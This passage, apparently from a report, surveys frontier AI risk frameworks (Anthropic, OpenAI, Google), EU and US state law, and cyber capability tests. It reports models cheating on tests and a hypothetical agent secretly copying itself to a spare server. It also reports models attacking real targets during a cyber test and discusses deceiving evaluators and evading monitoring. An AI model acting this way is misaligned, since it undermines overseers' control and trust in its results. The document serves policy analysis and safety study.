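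In the same version, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research. Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) split it into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up the growth of AI capability. These thresholds brought misalignment into the policy, because once a model crossed the one called AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had dealt with them.

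No model had triggered that duty by October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that the policy had so far come into force mainly for high-stakes human misuse, and they published a report on misalignment as practice for future obligations. The following February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

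The company was already writing misalignment reports for models that it said did not yet require them, and it rewrote the policy two weeks later.

### From safety levels to risk reports

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic has revised it four times since, and version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest. The policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit alone to the industry-wide recommendations.

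Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument is stronger for misuse than for loss of control, because a company that pauses removes the risk of its own model escaping its control, whatever its rivals do. The point about losing influence over the field still applies to loss of control.

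Anthropic also stopped setting fixed lists of controls for future models because it found them too rigid. It now prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue about a model's safety, and leaves open how to make that argument. It still uses the term "ASL" for protections already in place, such as ASL-3.

Two kinds of public document took over much of the work:

- **Frontier Safety Roadmaps** contain Anthropic's goals for improving its safeguards. The company grades its progress in public, but the goals are not hard commitments.
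- **Risk Reports** appear every three to six months. For each threat, Anthropic describes the models' abilities and behaviour, its safeguards and the risk that remains, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk.

Anthropic acknowledges that, with this flexibility, developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. Until such third parties exist, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each report.

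### The four threat models

Every Risk Report must cover at least the four threat models that Anthropic sets out in version 3.4.

Two of Anthropic's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold for non-novel weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. A model reaches the threshold for novel weapons if it could replace the scarce experts (perhaps a few hundred people) whom a well-funded team would need to develop one. Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19.

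The third threat model, "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", is the closest to loss of control. Anthropic applies it to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals autonomously. Together, these traits must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that permanently and considerably raises the chance of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) calls the corresponding threat model "sabotage".

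Reliance and access depend on how people use a model, so two copies of the same model can fall on different sides of the threshold. The network agent that hid its copy on a spare server would probably fall below the threshold in an ordinary company, because losing that network would not make a global catastrophe more likely. The same agent could well be above the threshold if it ran on the computers where Anthropic trains its next model. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a system might manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety, and later in governments.

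Anthropic sets a much higher bar for harm than OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, under which an agent that commits theft can count as a loss of control. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Its definition is also wider than "misaligned" suggests, because it includes a system that someone deliberately directed towards sabotage. If an engineer secretly trained a model to corrupt its successors, that would be misuse by most definitions, but Anthropic would assess the danger in this category.

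The recommended standard is a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out this kind of sabotage. At first, a developer could rely mainly on the model's limited abilities. As models become more capable, it would need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring, tests showing that the model can't commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it, since models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

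### Automated research and the doubling test

The last threat model is automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic's examples include energy, robotics and weapons, but for now it evaluates only AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is probably related to automation.

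Anthropic uses "dramatic acceleration" to mean twice the previous rate of progress in overall AI capability. This progress multiplies, so if capability normally grows by a factor of g in a year, two years' progress in one year is growth by a factor of g². In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so g is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling that rate would mean growth by a factor of 9² = 81 in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate, since twice the input rarely gives twice the progress.

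The new rate of progress must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause and that progress is likely to accelerate further if the trend continues. OpenAI's equivalent test for its Critical threshold requires a fivefold speed-up. The baselines differ, but Anthropic's test would probably be met much earlier.

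Anthropic's earlier wording left open whether the threshold would be crossed if AI tools doubled the speed of research but a chip shortage halved it, so that progress continued at its usual speed. In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed, because the trend might simply continue. It wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and admits that this has been difficult to define.

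Speed is only part of the concern about loss of control. Progress could look ordinary while AI systems did most of the research and people checked less and less of it. The test for whether AI can replace the whole research staff would detect only the end of that process, so the misalignment threat model would have to cover the middle.

### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

Anthropic calls a model beyond its threshold for automated research "highly capable", and it makes its firmest promises about such models. If Anthropic has a highly capable model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor that has or will soon have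 a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will make one that is at least as strong, again delaying if necessary.

Crossing the misalignment threshold triggers neither promise. Anthropic must say in its next Risk Report whether it thinks it has crossed the threshold and how much risk remains. Version 3.1 (2 April 2026) makes clear that the company can still pause if it chooses. All three companies therefore reserve their strongest written response on control for models that can automate AI research, and do less about models that are merely good at evading oversight.

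The threshold for automated research can also trigger outside review. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information that outside researchers would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must give at least one external reviewer an almost complete version of the report and ask for public comments. Since version 3.2 (29 April 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's board, has been able to ask for a review in other cases.

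Like Google, Anthropic pays particular attention to internal use. Its Risk Reports cover all its public models, but cover an unreleased model only if it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analysed. This deadline is more definite than any in Google's version 3.1, although the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes that decision.

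Google lists comparisons with rivals as relevant to misuse, while Anthropic may use them for any threat it covers, including misalignment. If these comparisons play a major part in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant, even if its own models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

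### Does Anthropic have a threshold for cyber misuse?

None of the four threat models in version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP is about helping people carry out cyberattacks, and the company's other documents follow the same division. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a May 2026 report on the model's testing, Anthropic (2026) presents its RSP evaluations (chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment) separately from its cyber evaluations. The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that offensive cyber has no chapter or formal rating in the company's second Risk Report either.

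Anthropic kept its Mythos 5 model from general release after pre-release tests showed a substantial advance in offensive cyber ability, ai.rud.is reports. Selected organisations can use it through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. The public got Fable 5, which has the same weights but more classifiers (automated filters) that block dangerous requests. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and responds to each differently.

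One of Anthropic's strictest release decisions concerned cyber risk, for which its main policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has no threshold. This is some evidence that a company can act firmly without one. But the policy contains no standard that outsiders can use to judge whether the next decision is consistent with the last, and Anthropic could relax its approach to cyber risk without changing the policy.

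Cyber ability still matters under Anthropic's RSP because it makes a misaligned model more dangerous. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August mainly because models had attacked real targets during a cyber test. OpenAI also links cyber ability to misalignment, but does so within its cybersecurity category.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework does formally include cyber risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that the company made the framework public on 19 December 2025. It explains how Anthropic complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Anthropic says the framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and "the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control", with tiers for evaluating models against these categories. The RSP remains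 the company's voluntary policy.

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) states that every member of the Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, has published a framework identifying advanced cyber threats as a key risk. This is true of Anthropic's compliance framework, although version 3.4 of the RSP has no cyber threshold.

Anthropic also wants governments to treat cyber as a catastrophic risk. In June 2026, it proposed legal obligations for frontier developers covering biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control (Anthropic, 2026). The fourth category was AI that automates its own research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. If governments adopted the proposal, the law would list cyber and loss of control together, which Anthropic's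 voluntary policy does not do.

Anthropic's voluntary policy orders cyber risk and loss of control differently from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's framework has High and Critical thresholds for cybersecurity and leaves most of loss of control to its research categories. Anthropic has thresholds for misalignment and automated research and leaves cyber to other policies. Google has a critical level for cyber and a lower, tracked level for misalignment. The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't necessarily reflect a disagreement about which danger is greater, because Anthropic's definition of catastrophe is unusually demanding, and a cyberattack could cost billions of dollars without meeting it.

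### The three companies compared

In the table, the threshold is the condition a model has to meet, and the trigger is the event that makes the response due.

| Company and document | Name of the category | Threshold | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | AI self-improvement | High: as useful as a very capable mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical: fully automated AI research | The model reaches the threshold | High: stronger security. Critical: development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
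| Same document | Cybersecurity (for the danger of a misaligned model with hacking skills) | High | Large-scale internal use | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Loss of control | Three exploratory tiers, combining skill at ordinary work with skill at evading oversight | Mainly external deployment | No deployment until the residual risk is acceptable; no particular safeguard for each tier |
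| Google, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | ML R&D and misalignment | Tracked: enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out the model undermining human control | External release or high-risk internal use | Periodic risk assessments, with more safeguards if the risk is unacceptable |
| Same document | ML R&D and misalignment | Critical: AI progress is substantially faster because of the model, or the model can do any AI research team's work | External release or high-risk internal use | A risk assessment with a safety case; Security Level 3 or 4 recommended |
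| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Reliance, access and subterfuge that make catastrophic sabotage plausible | A Risk Report every three to six months, or 30 days after Anthropic identifies a significantly riskier internal model | A published analysis of the remaining risk |
| Same document | Automated R&D in key domains | The model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff, or AI progress doubles in speed because of automation | Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold | External review if the public report omits important information; delay if Anthropic has a clear lead or its safeguards are weaker than those of uniformly careful competitors |

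## What do the law and other developers' frameworks require?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each decided where to put loss of control in their voluntary frameworks, but the law leaves developers less choice. A company that signs the European Union's code of practice must assess loss of control for every model the code covers. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to manage the risk that a model evades control and causes a catastrophe. None of these texts requires a developer to assess job losses.

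### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply either way, and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

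The independent experts who led the drafting assumed the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the relevant part of the code, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models.

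According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four "specified" risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and CBRN threats. The same four appear in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

The code defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to goal changes. The list also includes models creating or improving AI systems by themselves, so the code classes automated AI research under loss of control, much as Google does.

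This definition has no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. But the AI Act limits systemic risk to risks that are specific to the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely as other companies build on the model. These limits would exclude a harmless chatbot that nobody could switch off, which the definition alone would cover.

The code's definition of cyber offence covers models that make large, sophisticated attacks much easier for malicious people to carry out, or much more damaging. The code therefore separates misuse from loss of control in roughly the way most developers do.

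### Measurable tiers for loss of control

For each specified risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers of increasing risk, including at least one the model has not reached. It must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

Companies must base the tiers on capabilities, though they may add propensities. This suits cyber offence, where a model's own tendencies matter less. For loss of control, a company cannot define a tier only by how often a model disobeys. It must also specify what the model could do if it tried, such as evading a monitor. The rule is cautious, but it gives companies little guidance on how to count a bad tendency they have observed.

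The rule also helps explain why OpenAI wrote capability tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory. It is less clear how OpenAI meets the rule for harmful manipulation, because its published governance framework has no tiers for that risk. That document is only a summary of the framework OpenAI maintains under the code, so the full version may include them.

### Where the code leaves economic harm

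Beyond the specified risks, signatories must look for other systemic risks that their models could create. The code gives a long list of examples, including major accidents, threats to privacy, harm to the environment and concentration of power. The list includes "economic security" but does not mention jobs or wages.

A company that took economic security to include employment would then have to decide whether job losses from its model met the Act's definition of systemic risk. Mass unemployment would clearly have a significant impact on the EU market, and it could spread through the many businesses that build on a model. The risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is harder to establish. An employer can automate a lot of office work with a cheaper model that is a year behind the frontier, so a developer could reasonably say that the resulting job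 losses were not specific to its newest product.

Still, the code does not rule out slow harm. Speed is one of several features that count towards a risk being systemic, but it is not essential. Under the code, companies should also consider current rates of AI adoption when identifying risks, which is the sort of evidence an economist would want. A signatory could therefore include job losses and judge them by criteria other than capability tiers, an option the code does not allow for loss of control. But it could also reasonably argue for leaving them out.

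### California's definition of catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers who use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law focuses on "catastrophic risk", which must meet two conditions, according to the archived copy of the Act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The first is that a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. OpenAI's summary of this threshold mentions only deaths, not serious injuries.

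The second condition concerns what the model does. It must do at least one of the following:

1. Give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
3. Evade the control of its developer or user.

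The third item is California's version of loss of control, although the phrase appears elsewhere in the Act. Lawmakers listed loss of control among their reasons for passing the law, alongside hacking and biological attacks, and used the phrase again in the rules on reporting incidents, but did not define it in either place.

OpenAI's definition of loss of control combines the EU's wording with parts of California's. That is why it includes theft and extortion by an unsupervised model, even though a model can commit these crimes without escaping anyone's control. California's law covers them under the second item.

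California's second item counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, whereas most frameworks focus on how much a model helps a human attacker. Suppose a criminal used a model to write each piece of an attack on a hospital network, checked every step and launched the attack personally. Even if 60 patients died, the incident would not seem to fit the second item.

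It is less clear whether California's law covers the case from the first section, in which a criminal tells a network agent to delete a company's backups and encrypt its files. The criminal chose the goal but may not have supervised the work, and a court would have to decide whether giving one instruction amounts to meaningful oversight. The more of an attack a criminal delegates to the model, the more likely the law is to cover it. The EU's code covers both attacks if they are large and sophisticated enough, since the model enabled them.

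### Why gradual job loss falls outside

Suppose that 2,500 companies each adopt an AI agent and cut eight network administrators who earn $60,000 a year. Those 20,000 people lose $1.2 billion in annual pay, which is more than the damage threshold in California's SB 53. The law would not count this as a catastrophic risk, because the loss comes from 2,500 separate decisions, perhaps spread over several years, and not from a single incident.

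Removing the words "single incident" would not be enough to include job losses. If one giant employer dismissed all 20,000 people on the same morning, that might well count as one incident, but the law still would not cover it. The law measures financial harm by damage to property or loss of property, and future wages do not fit easily into either category, even though intangible property counts. More importantly, an agent that competently and lawfully runs a network cannot meet the second condition, however many people it replaces, because it has not helped anyone build a weapon, committed a crime or evaded control.

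The law's annual review is unlikely to change this. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions that determine which companies the law covers (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer), with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The review does not have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so lawmakers would probably have to address job losses themselves.

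The same wording also excludes passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI systems, because this might happen without any specific incident for a developer to assess.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 add no new categories of risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the definitions of catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois as "virtually identical". New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Davis Polk explains that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law. New York's financial regulator will have an office dedicated to the act. The New York and Illinois laws both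 take effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York and Illinois definitions also cover a model that evades its developer's control, and they exclude gradual job loss for the same reasons California's does.

Illinois differs mainly in requiring someone outside the company to check its compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that large developers must undergo annual independent audits, which neither California nor New York requires. In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the first chamber passed, the audits begin in 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

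The auditor's main task under that text is to check whether the company has followed the law's transparency rules, which require it, among other things, to follow its own framework. An audit could catch a developer that skipped a promised test for deception, but it would be less useful against one that had promised only an easy test, because the law lets each company define its own thresholds.

### What a developer must do before release

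The EU's code has much more detailed rules on assessment than the state laws do. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and start the assessment again. It also commits not to continue developing or using the model until the risk is acceptable.

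Several of the rules on testing matter particularly for loss of control:

- **Deception during tests.** The company must use state-of-the-art methods to reduce the chance that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately performing badly.
- **Realistic settings.** Evaluators must test the model with tools and software like those it is expected to have in use. A model with no access to a network cannot show whether it would copy itself across one.
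- **Access to unprotected versions.** Evaluators must be able to test the version with the fewest safeguards, and to read the model's chain of thought where appropriate.
- **Failure of safeguards.** The company must test how well its protections work and consider whether anything has circumvented or disabled them.
- **Outside evaluators.** Independent experts must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

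The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. That is long enough to run a large set of hacking tasks but may be too short to find a rare behaviour that appears only when a model works on the same project for months, so the code also requires monitoring after release.

The company then sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder for the company to show only favorable ones. It must also describe changes that affect the whole field, such as a new type of model whose chain of thought is harder for people to read. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report at least every six months.

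California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are both mainly about disclosure. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the legislature's intent as "to create more transparency", a phrase that also appears in SB 53. A large developer in California must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards and uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, though it need not use any.

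California's SB 53 sets no risk level at which a developer must withhold a model, but it requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A promise to pause therefore has more legal weight once a company includes it in its SB 53 framework. This gives companies reason both to be honest about their procedures and to promise less.

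### When a developer must report an incident

The EU's code and the state laws set different deadlines for incidents involving control. The Illinois column is based on the engrossed bill, and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms that the signed law includes the 72-hour deadline.

| Event | EU code | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
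| A model's weights leave secure storage without permission | 5 days, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days, but only if someone dies or is injured | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| People lose control of a model | No separate deadline; 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, but only if someone dies or is injured | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No separate deadline | 15 days, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | 72 hours, on the same conditions |
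| An incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |

Under the EU's code, companies have two days, the shortest deadline, to report that a model has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They must report a death within 10 days, and serious harm to health, property or the environment within 15. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

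If the network agent took its own weights out of secure storage when it secretly copied itself to a spare server, the EU's code would probably require a report within five days, even though nobody was hurt. California would not require a report of the copying or any loss of control unless someone was killed or injured.

The rule on deception would not apply either, because it covers a model that deceives its developer, and this agent deceived a customer. If the agent had done the same thing inside the company that built it, the developer would have to report it, provided the behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California's law therefore does more to reveal early signs of trouble in an AI laboratory than in an ordinary business, where many more copies of the model may be running.

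The state laws also exclude deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without this exception, developers would have to report their own successful safety tests and might run fewer of them. But it is unclear whether the exception covers deception during a test of something else, such as hacking skill, which may run on the same computers as a deception test but wasn't designed to elicit deception.

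Near misses get more attention in the EU. If a model almost caused a serious incident, a signatory may have to update its Model Report, because the event could undermine the company's argument that the risk is acceptable. This is useful for loss of control because developers can learn from an agent's near escape before one succeeds.

In California, the public will learn less about critical incidents than regulators will. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information each year, starting in 2027. These summaries may show how many critical incidents occurred, but probably not which company's model was responsible.

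### Models that a company uses internally

California's law requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The company must also review its assessments before deciding to use a model extensively inside the business.

Every three months, the developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing. These summaries are confidential, and Illinois has a similar requirement. They give officials information they would otherwise lack about unreleased models, but their reliability depends on the underlying assessments, and officials do not automatically receive the tests behind them.

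The EU's code covers internal use less directly. Signatories must assess a model throughout its life, including during development, and their decision about acceptable risk applies to using a model as well as selling it. But the full assessment has only one fixed deadline, before the model goes on the market, and the Model Report is due then too. A company could apparently use a powerful model for its own research for a year before the AI Office received a report on it. The report would then have to describe how the company had used the model, including any use to develop, oversee or test other models.

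For loss of control, California's regular summaries are therefore better timed, while the EU's reports should contain much more evidence. A regulator would be much better placed with both than with either alone.

### What the rules mean for other developers

These rules apply to any company that meets their conditions, whatever its voluntary framework contains. California's definition of a large frontier developer depends on computing power and revenue, not on where a company is based. The EU's duties apply to providers of the most advanced models on the European market, so a Chinese company that offered such a model there would have the same duties as an American one.

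If a company signed the EU's code and its framework covered only hacking and biological weapons, it would have to add loss of control and harmful manipulation, with measurable tiers for both. Under California's law, the company would have to address the risk of a model evading control, but it could do so within a broader category such as "autonomy" or "misalignment". Its framework could therefore comply with California's law without using the words "loss of control".

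METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has written a sample framework for a hypothetical developer. The framework lists loss of control alongside cyber offence and CBRN threats, in almost the same words as the EU's code. If more companies borrow this wording, their lists of risks will become easier to compare, but their tests may still differ greatly because developers can set very different tiers for the same definition.

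The code is hardest to apply to developers that publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Such a company can withdraw a model from its own website, but it cannot recall the copies on other people's computers or make their owners install a safer version. It therefore gives up much of its own ability to "modify, or shut down" the model, although each user can still switch off a local copy. The code's main suggestion is that a company might keep the weights private at first and widen access gradually as it learns how people use the model. For these developers, the assessment before release matters most, because they will have few ways to correct a mistake afterwards.

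## How do developers assess cyber misuse?

Developers assess cyber misuse in roughly five steps. They decide which attackers and targets to worry about, test what the model can do, judge how much it would help those attackers, add safeguards, and decide whether to release it and to whom. The steps can overlap. For example, OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra before it had finished rating the model. It released Astra on 3 September 2026 as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

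### Which attackers and which targets?

The cyber threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has three catastrophic scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each scenario, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker would need.

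An assessment of cyber misuse covers both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations, which would gain different things from the same model. A small criminal group may lack basic skills, so a model that reliably does routine work would help it a lot. An intelligence agency already has people for routine work and would gain more from a model that finds flaws its experts have missed.

OpenAI looks at whole campaigns as well as single requests, because an attacker can split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests and spread them across several accounts. An attacker could also take over a trusted security researcher's account.

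### What the tests measure

Cyber tests are fairly easy to mark because a successful attack leaves proof. In a capture-the-flag task, evaluators hide a piece of text in a computer system, and the model passes if it retrieves the text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has 96 short cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of difficulty, from tasks suited to a technical person with little security experience to those suited to an expert with more than ten years of it. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed expert tasks 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

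AISI compares very different tasks by how long they take human experts. It timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then works out how long a task can be, in human time, before a model's success rate falls below 80 per cent. The limit was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this limit had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold in a year.

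Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI cannot measure precisely by how much, because only six of its tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

AISI can make these comparisons because it gives every model the same tasks, the same simple agent software and the same budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. It keeps the budget low because, without this limit, recent models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The results are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting what a determined attacker could achieve with one. OpenAI similarly treats its own test results as a lower bound, since better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more ability.

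A checkable outcome can still mislead if the model takes a shortcut. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, which it defines as taking actions outside the scope of the task. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model that gets the hidden text by exploiting the test environment hasn't shown the skill the task was meant to measure. ExploitGym, a benchmark that OpenAI uses, therefore counts a success only if a separate AI judge confirms that the model used the intended flaw.

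Test scores can also overstate a model's ability if it saw the answers in training. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws, which is stronger evidence of its ability than the perfect score.

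### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Short tasks cannot show whether a model could carry out a whole operation, because models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive cyber skills, created the benchmark *CyScenarioBench* in response to this problem.

AISI tests this with "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers in four connected sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the steps form nine milestones, so evaluators can measure partial progress. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the budget for a short task.

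| Results published | Model | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. It averaged 22 steps across its ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, luck could explain part of the rise from three successes to six, since a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for three successes in ten is about 11 to 60 per cent.

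The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had previously completed this network, which focuses on industrial control technology. The April version had got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) placed it significantly below the leading models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports the single completed attempt. Judging by the titles of the posts AISI had published by 26 October, this is its latest result on the network. Irregular ran the outside cyber tests in Astra's system card, and AISI's contribution to the card covers how easily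 people can monitor the model.

The simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones because it has no active defenders, lacks common security tools, and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but AISI cannot say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested models on several networks and included some defences. In June it found them still "far from reliable end-to-end attackers", because their results varied widely between runs and they left signs that a defender could notice. Astra was released after that test.

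### How much would an attacker gain?

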